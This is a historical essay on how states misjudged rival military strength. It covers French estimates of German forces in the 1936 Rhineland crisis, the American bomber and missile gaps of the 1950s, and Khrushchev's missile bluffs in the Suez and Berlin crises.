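Much of the evidence that Germany would simply have left comes from what Germans said later. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, recalled him saying more than once that the 48 hours after the march were the most exciting of his life, and that a French advance would have forced a humiliating withdrawal. General Alfred Jodl testified at Nuremberg that the French covering army alone could have blown the Germans "to pieces". The tank commander Heinz Guderian told French officers after the war that a French advance would have brought Hitler down.

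Hitler, Jodl and Guderian all had reasons to describe the German position as hopeless. A weak German force made Hitler appear to have shown more nerve. Jodl was on trial for helping to plan aggressive war, and *The First Capitulation* (Parker, 1956) quotes him citing the small size of the force as evidence that Germany had no aggressive intention. Guderian's remark shifted some of the blame for the war to his French listeners. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel made a similar comment at Nuremberg, and Gamelin thought he wanted to make the French army look ridiculous. The French memoirs need the same caution, because Gamelin and the foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, wrote theirs to defend their own actions.

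Evidence from the 1930s does show that the Germans were afraid. François-Poncet noticed that Hitler was agitated on 2 March, and Hitler wavered again before the march when he heard rumours that the plan had leaked. During the Spanish Civil War, a German officer told the American reporter H. R. Knickerbocker that the general staff had thought the move suicidal, and that even a French mobilisation would have forced a retreat. The officer had less motive than Jodl to say this, but he was still only giving his opinion of what Hitler would have done.

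Guderian's claim that Hitler would have fallen is harder to believe. The historian Ernest May found no evidence that the generals who later turned against Hitler were already opposing him in early 1936. In his account, the officer corps wanted the Rhineland back and disagreed with Hitler only about when to take it. J. T. Emmerson, who wrote a book on the crisis, concluded that Hitler never got on better with his generals than in 1935 and 1936. Lemay adds that the generals had been asking for the move since the end of 1933.

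### The French estimate of German forces

French leaders believed they faced a much larger force. The French army's estimate is usually quoted as 295,000 German troops in the Rhineland, though at least one history gives 265,000. The French staff reached a total this large by counting soldiers together with the police, the labour service (compulsory work for young men before their military service) and Nazi party formations such as the SS.

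| Figure for the Rhineland | Who gave it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | German Foreign Office, at first | Troops entering the zone |
| 9,500 | German Foreign Office, later that day | Troops entering the zone, with thirteen artillery detachments |
| 30,000 to 35,000 | Later histories | Nineteen infantry battalions and their artillery |
| 50,000 | Shirer's diary | Four divisions |
| 60,000 to 65,000 | Sum of the later figures | Soldiers and armed police |
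| 295,000 | French army staff | Soldiers, police, labour service and party formations |

French officers counted the whole German army in much the same way. A French general's article from the period, reprinted on a blog as *The French Army in 1936* (2018), starts with about 480,000 soldiers at the end of 1935. It adds the police and the SS, apparently to reach 550,000, and then 200,000 men in the labour service. A forum post by Raúl M., in *Rhineland Occupation*, summarises a German book that attributes a similar count to the French general staff: 520,000 soldiers, 30,000 police, 40,000 SS men and 200,000 in the labour service, 790,000 in all. A forum post is a weak source, but its figures for the police and the SS total 70,000, which matches the difference between the general's 480,000 and 550,000.

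According to the same post, the armed SS had only about 6,000 men and the labour service had no military training. Counting the police was more reasonable, at least in the Rhineland, because they had military equipment and the army absorbed them on the day of the march. If the estimate of 295,000 included all the real soldiers and police, it also included about 230,000 people who could have added little to the defence. The French also estimated that Germany had 1,800 tanks when it had 720, all of a single light model.

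Critics have accused the French army of inflating the number to excuse its inaction, and there is some reason for suspicion. Gamelin says in his memoirs that on 9 March he told his senior commanders to be ready to take up their posts, but another general who was present remembered him giving a gloomy account of what the army could do. Giro finds that the military leaders were happy to leave the decision to the politicians, who they thought were unlikely to vote to act alone.

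However, French officers were already counting the whole German army this way, so the staff did not invent the method for the occasion. The staff may have thought it prudent to treat anyone in uniform as a soldier and also found the result convenient, as Murray suspects of the British chiefs of staff before Munich. If so, the estimate was biased but not a deliberate lie.

### Why France did not march

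France had a large army but no force ready to advance at short notice. Everyone in Paris expected Germany to remilitarise the Rhineland sooner or later, yet the army had no concrete plans for driving it out. Gamelin told the government that this would require full mobilisation, which would cost 30 million francs a day and might lead to a general war. The first large force available was the *couverture*, or covering army, the last stage of readiness before general mobilisation. It would have had about 60 divisions and 1.5 million men, but the government would first have had to call up many of them. (Giro thinks that Jodl meant only the regular garrisons of the Maginot Line when he spoke of the covering army.) The country was also in a financial crisis, and a general election was seven weeks away.

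The movements that frightened Blomberg were therefore defensive. The United Press Association's *Rhine Defences*, a 9 March report, describes regiments from Metz and Thionville moving up to finish manning the fortifications. The French War Ministry stressed to reporters that these troops were not at war strength and that it had brought none from other parts of France.

The Locarno treaty made it harder for France to act alone. It obliged Britain and Italy to help France if Germany attacked, but also to help Germany if France attacked. If France marched without their agreement, it risked looking like the aggressor, and Britain would not agree. Eden, by now foreign secretary, had suggested in February that Britain and France should negotiate away their rights in the zone while those rights still had bargaining value. After the march he advised France against military action. On 8 March the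 British war secretary told the German ambassador that the British people would fight if Germany invaded France, but not over the Rhineland. The British army could have sent at most two divisions with obsolete equipment, after three weeks of preparation.

Many historians have concluded from this that France could hardly have acted differently. Giro attributes this view to Emmerson, Stephen Schuker and Donald Cameron Watt, who also deny that Germany would have withdrawn without a fight. They think the chance to stop Hitler without risking a major war had passed before 1936. *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* (Watt, 1956) describes Hitler's practical calculations as "entirely justified".

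Ripsman and Levy (2007) stress that British and French leaders believed Germany was already stronger. Leaders who think they have already fallen behind have more reason to delay and rearm than to strike early.

Shirer, in contrast, called March 1936 the last chance to halt Nazi Germany without risking a serious war. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection, likewise holds that French troops could quickly have halted the operation. Parker argues more carefully that a large attack by the covering army promised success, because many German soldiers were poorly trained and Germany had no trained reserves. The German high command apparently took French strength seriously. According to the forum summary, it estimated afterwards that France had about 200,000 men available against Germany.

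Parker also counts the Polish and Czech armies on France's side. Czechoslovakia was firmly committed, but Poland's foreign minister promised France his support while assuring the German ambassador that Poland would do nothing if France moved into the Rhineland.

Parker is probably right that France would have won, but it would have had to prepare for a real war. The U.S. Naval Institute's article similarly describes the German force as too small to threaten France but too large to throw out with a quick police action. Shirer's account leaves out this preparation and the political decision it would have required.

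That decision may not have been as impossible as it looked. Georges Mandel was the only French minister to call for immediate military action, but Parker thinks the prime minister, Albert Sarraut, could probably have won the cabinet's support if he had had a firmer foreign minister than Flandin. Parker quotes Jean Zay, another member of the government, who said that whenever he had seen a minister make a definite proposal in his own field, it had been accepted, but that Flandin proposed nothing.

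### Strength or resolve?

Hitler's officials understated the size of the force he sent into the Rhineland, and the French overestimated it through their own methods. Germany's boasts about its air force may have added to a general impression of German strength, since French leaders considered their own air force inferior. But the march itself was a fait accompli, and it depended on France being unwilling to fight over territory that most people in Britain, and many in France, regarded as Germany's own.

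If Hitler was bluffing, it was about his resolve. He moved troops into the garrisons and announced that Germany would yield to no force, which implied that he would fight to keep them there. It isn't clear whether he would have, and he may not have known himself. His reply to Blomberg suggests that he planned to decide only if the French crossed the border.

An accurate count of German troops would have made marching more attractive to France, though perhaps not by enough. Suppose that, compared with accepting the occupation, France valued a German retreat at 1 and believed a war would leave it 4 worse off. Marching would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of a retreat was above 80 per cent. If better information about German numbers had cut the expected loss from war to 2, the threshold would still have been 67 per cent. French leaders would have needed to be fairly sure that Hitler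 was bluffing about his resolve to fight, which they could not have learned from a troop count.

The French government received good information about Germany's weakness. On 8 March the French consul general in Cologne, Jean Dobler, telegraphed Flandin that the German army was not yet ready for war, that the economy was vulnerable and that the public did not fully support Hitler's gamble. He warned that France would lose all credibility in Germany unless it reacted at once and very firmly. The government did not base its policy on his advice.

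The timing also suggests the inflated estimate was not decisive. France had failed to plan for the march long before anyone counted the troops, and British ministers had their own reasons for refusing to fight. The estimate mainly helped French leaders defend a choice they would probably have made anyway. But it could have mattered if the cabinet was as open to persuasion as Parker believes, because accurate numbers would have given Mandel a better argument.

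France also made threats that it was not prepared to carry out. Sarraut's speech on 8 March was so sharp that the German government kept it out of the newspapers, and Flandin later hinted in London that France was ready for war. The Germans could judge these threats by watching what France did, without having to test them by force. On the day of Sarraut's speech, the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, wrote in his diary that France wanted to take the matter to the League of Nations and so would not act.

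## Why did Americans believe in a bomber gap and a missile gap?

In the 1950s many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range nuclear weapons. They feared a "bomber gap" from 1955 and a "missile gap" from late 1957, but neither gap existed. Soviet displays and boasts encouraged both beliefs, but American analysts supplied most of the numbers themselves, much as French officers had when they counted German forces in 1936.

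*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the missile gap, lists Soviet secrecy first among the gap's causes. The Soviet Union barred foreigners from most of its territory, and for most of the decade Western agencies had no spies with access to its missile programmes. American agencies set out their conclusions in National Intelligence Estimates, joint assessments to which dissenting agencies could add footnotes. The estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles at first depended almost entirely on the intelligence staff of the US Air Force, which was also asking Congress for its own bombers and missiles.

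### The air show of July 1955

At the May Day parade of 1954, the Soviet air force displayed a single new four-engined jet bomber, which the Americans called the Bison. In April 1955, American observers saw as many as ten flying together in rehearsals for that year's parade. The National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), a declassified briefing for the National Security Council, records what the Air Force inferred from the sighting. Analysts had not expected series production to begin until that summer, and had forecast 50 jet heavy bombers in service by mid-1957. The Air Force reasoned that if ten could fly at once, at least 17 must exist. It concluded that production had begun in August 1954 and that the Soviet Union would have built 247 by the end of 1957.

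Rain cancelled the May Day fly-past, but photographs of the rehearsals had already established that there were at least 13 Bison bombers, according to the CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955). The Air Force's guess about the existing fleet was therefore reasonable, but its forecast of future production had much weaker support. The Defense Department soon made the sightings public, and a press report in Papers Past quotes an American general's conclusion that "we have been underestimating the Russians".

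In a well-known story, the Soviet Union then tricked Western observers at its Aviation Day show in July by flying the same bombers past them more than once. In one version, ten Bisons flew past, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more. In another, from Arms Control Wonk (2012), the same ten Bisons and Bears (a turboprop bomber) passed six times. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, writes that American attachés counted 28 Bisons in three groups on 13 July. He adds that some analysts later wondered whether the same aircraft had flown past twice, but that nobody has confirmed it.

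Records from the time do not support any of these versions. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1955) of 4 July, the day after the show, lists 12 Bisons and 7 Bears, and notes that the new types appeared in no greater numbers than at earlier rehearsals. *Great Display of Russian Air Power* (Brodney, 1955), a United Press report from Moscow, also describes 12 Bisons in formation. If the bombers did circle back, the trick did not raise the American count of 12, which was below the 13 already established from photographs.

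The display may still have misled people the way German airfields had misled General Vuillemin. The Air Force assumed that about half of the Soviet Union's Bisons had flown, but some CIA analysts later suggested that all of them had. Brodney thought the bomber appeared to be in mass production, and Soviet censors passed his report. In Washington, Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had once run the Air Force, said the show meant the United States had lost some of its superiority in the air.

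### How analysts arrived at 500 bombers

By 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate allowed for 500 Soviet bombers able to attack the United States within four or five years. At one point the Air Force forecast 600 to 800 Bison bombers alone. Kaplan explains how its analysts reached such totals. They knew a factory at Fili, in Moscow, built all the Bisons, and they worked out its floor space from German aerial photographs from the Second World War. They assumed that it ran two shifts and that its output would rise along a "learning curve" familiar from American aircraft plants. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would soon open a second factory.

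The Air Force believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. Its analysts readily accepted evidence for a force of that size and were slow to accept evidence against it.

A CIA team under Edward Proctor, which studied the Soviet economy, found a way to check the production figures. The Air Force's calculations depended on the factory building Bisons in batches of ten. American attachés had photographed the numbers on the bombers' tails, and Proctor's team found aircraft with numbers such as 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none from 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave dates of manufacture. Number 31 was built about as long after number 24 as 24 was after 22, which was too soon for the factory to have built six aircraft between 24 and 31. The team concluded that each batch contained only five.

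The Air Force objected that the sample was too small. The strength of that objection depends on how many aircraft the attachés had photographed. If each batch had contained ten bombers, a randomly photographed bomber would have had an even chance of carrying a number from the upper half. The chance of seeing no numbers from the upper half would have been 1 in 32 with five aircraft photographed, and about 1 in 1,000 with ten.

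The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, provided more direct evidence. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, U-2s made five flights over the Soviet Union between 20 June and 10 July 1956. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons, and the photographs proved that claim wrong. Kaplan writes that the dispute continued until the autumn of 1957. Both accounts can be right if the photographs settled how many bombers existed in 1956 but the agencies kept arguing about how many the factory would build later.

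| Period | Earlier forecast | Revised estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1955 | No series production yet | At least 17 Bisons | At least 13, from photographs |
| Summer 1956 | No comparable figure | Almost 100 Bisons, according to the Air Force | U-2 photographs disproved the claim |
| 1957 | 50 jet heavy bombers in service by mid-year | 247 built by the end of the year | 10 Bisons in the May Day fly-past |
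| Longer term | 500 long-range bombers by 1960 or 1961 | About 125 advanced bombers instead of 700 | About 90 Bisons and Bears in service |

The 1957 fly-past figure comes from the CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957). It counts only the aircraft on display, though that number was no higher than two years earlier. The revised figure of 125 comes from a history that Weapons and Warfare cites. The figure of 90 comes from an undated CIA paper and is itself an American estimate, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

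### From bombers to missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real. In Jervis's terms Sputnik was an index, because no country could fake a satellite that the whole world could track. It showed that Soviet engineers could build a very powerful rocket, but not how many missiles their factories were making.

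That November, the American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it ran a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. Kaplan finds no solid evidence for the estimate of 500. In his account, Air Force intelligence had lost confidence in its forecast of 500 bombers, so it replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. Proctor's team had won the argument about the factory without changing the assumption about what the Soviet Union wanted.

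The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a good space rocket but an awkward weapon. It needed an enormous launch site and used a fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The Americans could detect the tests but did not know about this decision, and they reasonably assumed that a country testing a missile meant to deploy it.

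From January 1957, Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake with statements that made their missile programme sound much more advanced than it was. On 5 February 1959, Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter report, in a once-secret CIA history that Bird and Bird include, that Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow accepted this claim as fact in a paper that June. Both were among the government's most careful analysts, and Proctor had helped to expose the error about bombers.

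### One set of evidence, several forecasts

The first sign that the missile forecast was wrong was the small number of Soviet ICBM tests. The CIA had counted only six by August 1958. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the agency was missing many more. A committee under an Air Force colonel investigated and found no evidence of missed tests. Its members suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles in their count.

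Lanphier argued that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, so the Soviet Union must have carried out more than six if it was going to deploy 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. But a low number of tests could also mean that the forecast was too high, and Dulles and his staff reluctantly reached that conclusion over the following months. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met again in August, there had been only 15, and it decided that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace.

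In February 1960 the agencies moved the date by which they expected the Soviet Union to have 500 missiles back to mid-1963 or later. By August they could no longer agree on a single forecast, and that month's estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives their figures for missiles on launchers in mid-1961 as 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force.

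The disagreement was about how to interpret a lack of evidence. In the spring of 1960, a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only one, the known test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and rated four others as possible. Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, and he found no trace of work on that scale. Air Force officers replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and ICBMs, claimed the Russians were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries.

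U-2s had photographed the main test sites but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might put missiles. Eisenhower had suspended the flights for 16 months during the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected launch sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

### The 1960 election

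The dispute became public in 1960, a presidential election year. In January, Dulles faced a hostile Senate hearing under Lyndon Johnson, a leading Democrat, who wanted to know why the official estimate had changed. A former defence secretary had said in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor now said there was no gap, explaining that analysts had begun to estimate what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Senators suspected that the administration had changed its method to get a more comfortable answer.

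Secrecy in Washington made suspicions worse. Democratic senators heard the Air Force's figures but didn't know about the lower Army and Navy estimates, the U-2 photographs or how the figure of 500 had been used first for bombers and then for missiles. President Eisenhower knew all this, and in 1958 he had asked his staff secretary to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. The answer made him doubt the missile gap. He met Symington that August and told him that the senator's sources in the Air Force did not know everything, but he could not mention the U-2.

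John F. Kennedy, one of the senators who had backed the Air Force, attacked the administration over the missile gap in his campaign and won the presidency in November. He and his allies gained politically from the claim, but most of them had little reason to think it was false. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, also had little reason to doubt it. They tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they considered cautious assumptions, and did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

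### Corona and the estimate of September 1961

Corona was a secret programme of satellites that photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped the film back to earth. After many failures, its first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, although the images were less sharp. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site, and by the summer of 1961 analysts had identified two launch complexes and ruled out many suspected sites.

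Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, provided separate evidence. In the spring of 1961 he told his contacts that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM programme that hardly existed, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually build many missiles. His word alone did not settle the matter, and in June the American intelligence agencies' main estimate of the current Soviet force was still 50 to 100 launchers.

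The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces NIE 11-8/1-61, issued on 21 September. The agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25 and expected little growth in the coming months. They believed they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs. The Air Force dissented, putting the existing force at about 50.

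The agencies also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Soviet leaders therefore had a basis for claiming great missile strength against America's allies, but most of their ability to strike the United States still came from bombers and submarines.

| Mid-year | Forecast of February 1960 | Estimates of August 1960 (Army and Navy / CIA / Air Force) | Estimate of September 1961 | Launchers actually deployed |
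|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | A few / in between / 35 | Not covered | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 50 / 150 / 200 | 10–25 in September | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | — | No agreed figure (Air Force: 100) | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 200 / 400 / 700 | 75–125 (Air Force: 250) | 91 |

The last column comes from the CIA's later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. Even the September estimate was too high for 1961, but its forecast for 1963 was right. The lowest forecast made in August 1960 was more than twelve times too high for the following summer.

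The public soon learned of the change. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread alarm about the missile gap, reported that the official maximum estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles had fallen from about 200 to well under 50. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, officially asserted American superiority in an October speech.

### How much was Soviet deception?

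Soviet deception played only a small part in the American belief in a bomber gap. The Bison bombers over Moscow were real, and the Americans counted them correctly. The forecasts of several hundred came from American assumptions about a factory and about Soviet aims. The Soviet Union contributed mainly by preventing anyone from checking those assumptions.

Soviet bluffing contributed more to the missile gap than to the bomber gap, since Khrushchev's claim about mass production was false and CIA analysts believed it. But the forecast of 500 missiles came more than a year before he made that claim. The forecasts fell in early 1960, after some of his loudest boasts, because analysts gave more weight to the slow pace of testing. The boasts probably helped prolong the error and gave Eisenhower's critics something to quote, but they probably don't explain why the error was so large to begin with.

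Soviet secrecy did more than Khrushchev's boasts to make Americans believe in a missile gap. Secrecy normally helps a state hide weapons it has, but here it hid that the Soviet Union lacked the missiles Khrushchev claimed. He could make those claims whether or not they were true, and an opponent that could see the launch sites would have had no reason to believe them.

### The effect on American weapons

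The United States would have built a large nuclear force even if it had not believed in either gap. Arms Control Wonk notes that a presidential commission was already calling for more bombers in January 1948, and the Air Force's main long-range bomber, the B-52, existed before the sightings of 1955. The Atlas missile program was well under way before Sputnik, and the first American ICBM unit went into service in 1959, before any significant Soviet deployment.

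The false estimates increased the pressure to build more weapons and build them faster. The campaign for higher bomber production intensified after the July 1955 air show, and the American fleet eventually peaked at more than 2,500 bombers. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the American government started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for striking the Soviet Union. It is hard to say how much of this was due to belief in a missile gap, because Sputnik would have alarmed Americans even if every estimate had been correct.

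Fear of a surprise attack also led the United States to make its forces harder to destroy. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued in 1959 that the number of American missiles mattered less than how many would survive a Soviet first strike. The Air Force spread its bombers among more bases and planned to keep some in the air. It also developed the Minuteman, an ICBM that it could disperse among protected underground launchers, while the Navy built submarines that could each carry 16 Polaris missiles. There was a good case for Minuteman and Polaris whatever the size of the Soviet force, because they were designed to survive an attack. But the urgency depended on the inflated forecasts. On the Army and Navy's figures, Soviet missiles would not seriously threaten the American bomber force until mid-1963, when both new missiles would be entering service.

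A mistaken count is a weaker explanation for the size of the Minuteman force. According to Gresham, a writer on military history, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted American ICBMs to match the Soviet total, while Strategic Air Command pressed for 10,000. The United States eventually built about 1,000 Minuteman launchers. Since McNamara had known from September 1961 that the Soviet force was small, he could have matched it with far fewer. Concern about future Soviet growth and pressure from the Air Force probably explain the final number better than a continuing belief in the gap.

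### Bias, self-interest or caution?

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon treated the missile gap as a case of "biased overestimation" in a 2009 article, *Assessing Capabilities in International Politics*. The errors fit that description, because every forecast in the table that the agencies made in 1960 was too high. If analysts had just been guessing, some forecasts should have been too low.

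That pattern alone does not prove bias, because all the forecasts relied on the same assumption, that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely. One mistaken assumption can push every estimate in the same direction, even if the analysts are careful and impartial. The figure of 500 is better evidence of bias, because the analysts kept it after the bomber forecast collapsed and they had lost the evidence for it.

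Kaplan puts more emphasis on bureaucratic interest. A high estimate of the Soviet force helped the Air Force justify its own bombers and missiles, while a low one helped the Army and Navy, which were competing with it for money. The Air Force's forecasts were the highest and the Army's and Navy's the lowest, with those of the CIA, which had no such weapons to buy, in between. But self-interest explains these differences better than it explains why all the forecasts were too high. Even the Army and Navy overestimated the Soviet force, against their own financial interest. A low forecast doesn't prove better judgement either. The head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, because he doubted that its scientists were capable of it.

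Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". An annex to the June 1961 estimate (CIA 1961), which explains why the subject was so uncertain, partly supports that judgment. Large missiles were new to both countries, and the Soviet Union might plan to use them differently, so American experience was an unreliable guide. An analyst might also think it safer to overestimate an enemy than to leave the country exposed. That is a good reason to prepare for a large force, but it doesn't make a large force the most likely one. Policymakers who receive only the cautious figure can't tell whether it is also the most likely one.

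The agencies' response to new evidence helps distinguish caution from bias. The CIA's analysts had accepted too much in 1957 and 1959, but they cut their forecasts as the tests fell behind schedule and again when the satellite photographs arrived. In 1960 the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700, after the working group had found no operational sites outside the test range. It cut the figure to 250 in September 1961, which was still nearly three times the number the Soviet Union went on to deploy.

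## What did Khrushchev's missile claims win and cost him?

Between 1956 and 1962, Khrushchev and his ministers used Soviet missiles, real or imagined, to seek political concessions in four major crises. He usually gained something, but less than he wanted. Each time, his opponents also had reasons to give way that had little to do with how many missiles he had.

| Crisis | What Khrushchev wanted | What he got | Other reasons for the result |
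|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | An end to the attack on Egypt | A cease-fire the next day | American financial pressure |
| Berlin, 1958–59 | Western troops out of West Berlin | Talks and a visit to the United States | The city's exposed position |
| Berlin, 1961 | The same | Western acceptance of the Berlin Wall | The Wall left Western rights in West Berlin intact |
| Cuba, 1962 | Missiles on the island | A promise not to invade Cuba, and the secret removal of American missiles from Turkey | Kennedy's wish to avoid war |

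Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush of RAND were the first to analyse the deception at length. Their book *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965) compared what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done. Horelick and Rush had no access to Soviet records. As Mihalka explains in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, Western analysts had to infer Soviet aims by comparing public claims with the forces the country built. Later historians, including Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, could use Soviet archives.

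### Suez, November 1956

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and Israel, Britain and France attacked it that autumn. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, demanding that Britain stop. He asked where Britain would have been "if she had been attacked by more powerful States", and said that some countries could have used rockets instead of ships and aircraft. The letter appears in *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (Keesing's, 1956).

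Bulganin asked about rockets but did not commit himself to firing any. He wrote that his government was determined to use force to restore peace, but he linked this to a proposal for joint action with the United States, which the White House called "unthinkable". No Soviet missile in service could reach London from Soviet territory, though Soviet bombers could.

Britain accepted a cease-fire the next day, which made the threat look effective, but Britain was also running out of money. Holders of sterling were selling it, and the United States would not support an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund while the fighting continued. Eden replied to Bulganin that the operation had almost achieved its aim of separating Israel and Egypt, and condemned the Soviet Union for crushing an uprising in Hungary that same week. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, replied that he doubted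 "menaces" would bring peace.

The timing of the withdrawal also suggests that American pressure mattered more than the rocket threat, which was weeks old by the time Britain and France decided to withdraw. American records in the Office of the Historian's *Referral of the Middle East Item to the U.N. General Assembly* place that decision between 7 November and 4 December, when Europe was short of oil and needed American help to get more.

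The threat may still have added to the pressure, because it came when Britain and France had quarrelled with the ally that protected them. NATO's commander, General Alfred Gruenther, did not publicly warn of retaliation until 13 November, a week after the cease-fire, according to Time's *As Day Follows Night* (1956). Khrushchev could easily conclude from the sequence of events that rocket threats worked.

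### The Berlin ultimatum of 1958

Berlin was inside communist East Germany, but American, British and French troops had occupied West Berlin since the end of the Second World War. East Germans could cross into West Berlin and leave for the West, and many skilled workers did. On 27 November 1958 Khrushchev demanded a German peace treaty and the conversion of West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". As the Cold War International History Project recounts, he threatened to sign a separate treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes into Berlin if the Western powers did not make enough progress within six months.

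Four days after Khrushchev first raised the Berlin issue in a speech, the American, British and French ambassadors in Moscow agreed that he was most likely worried about East Germany's weakness and West Germany's growing military strength, according to a telegram reproduced by Alpha History. Soviet records largely support their view. Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, adds that Khrushchev had just seen the United States defend Taiwan while discouraging it from invading mainland China. If Americans under pressure would accept two Chinas, they might also accept two Germanys. Zubok calls the ultimatum "ninety percent improvisation". The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did not draft the treaties until Christmas Eve, and he expected the West to reject them.

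Khrushchev falsely claimed to be mass-producing ICBMs in February 1959, while his Berlin ultimatum was still running. Almost a year later, *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (Gallagher and Southard, 1960), a paper for the CIA, still started from the "rapid growth" of Soviet ICBM forces. Western governments nevertheless refused to leave Berlin. According to an internal CIA history (1975), the campaign "withered away" in 1959 when NATO stood together.

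Khrushchev also undercut the threat in private. Soon after the ultimatum, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington passed a note to Vice-President Richard Nixon promising no war over Berlin. In January 1959 Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, told Eisenhower the same thing in more diplomatic language. These messages made an accidental war less likely, but they also gave the Americans less reason to concede.

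Khrushchev won attention. The four powers' foreign ministers discussed Germany at Geneva, and Eisenhower invited him to the United States that September. Eisenhower also acknowledged that the situation in West Berlin was "abnormal", and Khrushchev put off his deadline. He had wanted a visit and direct talks with Eisenhower since early 1958, so this was a success, but the Western troops stayed in West Berlin. Missiles were not essential to this success, since Soviet and East German forces could have blockaded West Berlin without them.

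In March 1960 Khrushchev tried another nuclear bluff. Eisenhower had suggested sharing more nuclear secrets with allies, and Khrushchev wrote to him that if West Germany received nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have every reason to give them to its own friends, by which he meant China. According to Zubok, Khrushchev had already decided not to give the Chinese any. Khrushchev's planned summit with Eisenhower in Paris collapsed in May, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

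### Vienna and the Berlin Wall

Khrushchev was more confident by the spring of 1961. The Soviet Union had successfully tested an improved ICBM in February, and in April it put the first man into space. The journalist Kempe recounts that early in Kennedy's presidency, Khrushchev boasted in Sverdlovsk that his country had the "most powerful rocket weapons in the world". He told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war that would kill hundreds of millions just because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty with East Germany.

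In June he met Kennedy in Vienna. Kennedy offered to leave things as they were, including in Berlin. Khrushchev repeatedly used the word "war" and then renewed his ultimatum.

Kennedy responded on 25 July with a speech announcing military preparations and warning that the United States would fight for West Berlin. American agencies still greatly overestimated the Soviet ICBM force, but he did not give way.

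The speech alarmed Khrushchev. He told a meeting of communist leaders in August that the United States was a "barely governed state" and that Kennedy might be too weak to restrain those who wanted war. Zubok finds that Khrushchev worried more about an accidental war than about which side had more missiles, and did not discuss the nuclear balance at that meeting. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later argued instead that a changing nuclear balance had emboldened Khrushchev and that the whole crisis was an exercise in atomic diplomacy. Each account could be right about a different stage of the crisis, because Khrushchev was much bolder in April than in August.

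On 13 August East Germany began closing the border inside Berlin. The Wall stopped the loss of workers, which was Khrushchev's most urgent problem, but he had demanded much more. In Zubok's account, Khrushchev adopted an old proposal by the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, to get out of the crisis. A later CIA essay, drawing on the historian Hope Harrison, describes the Wall as almost entirely East Germany's own project.

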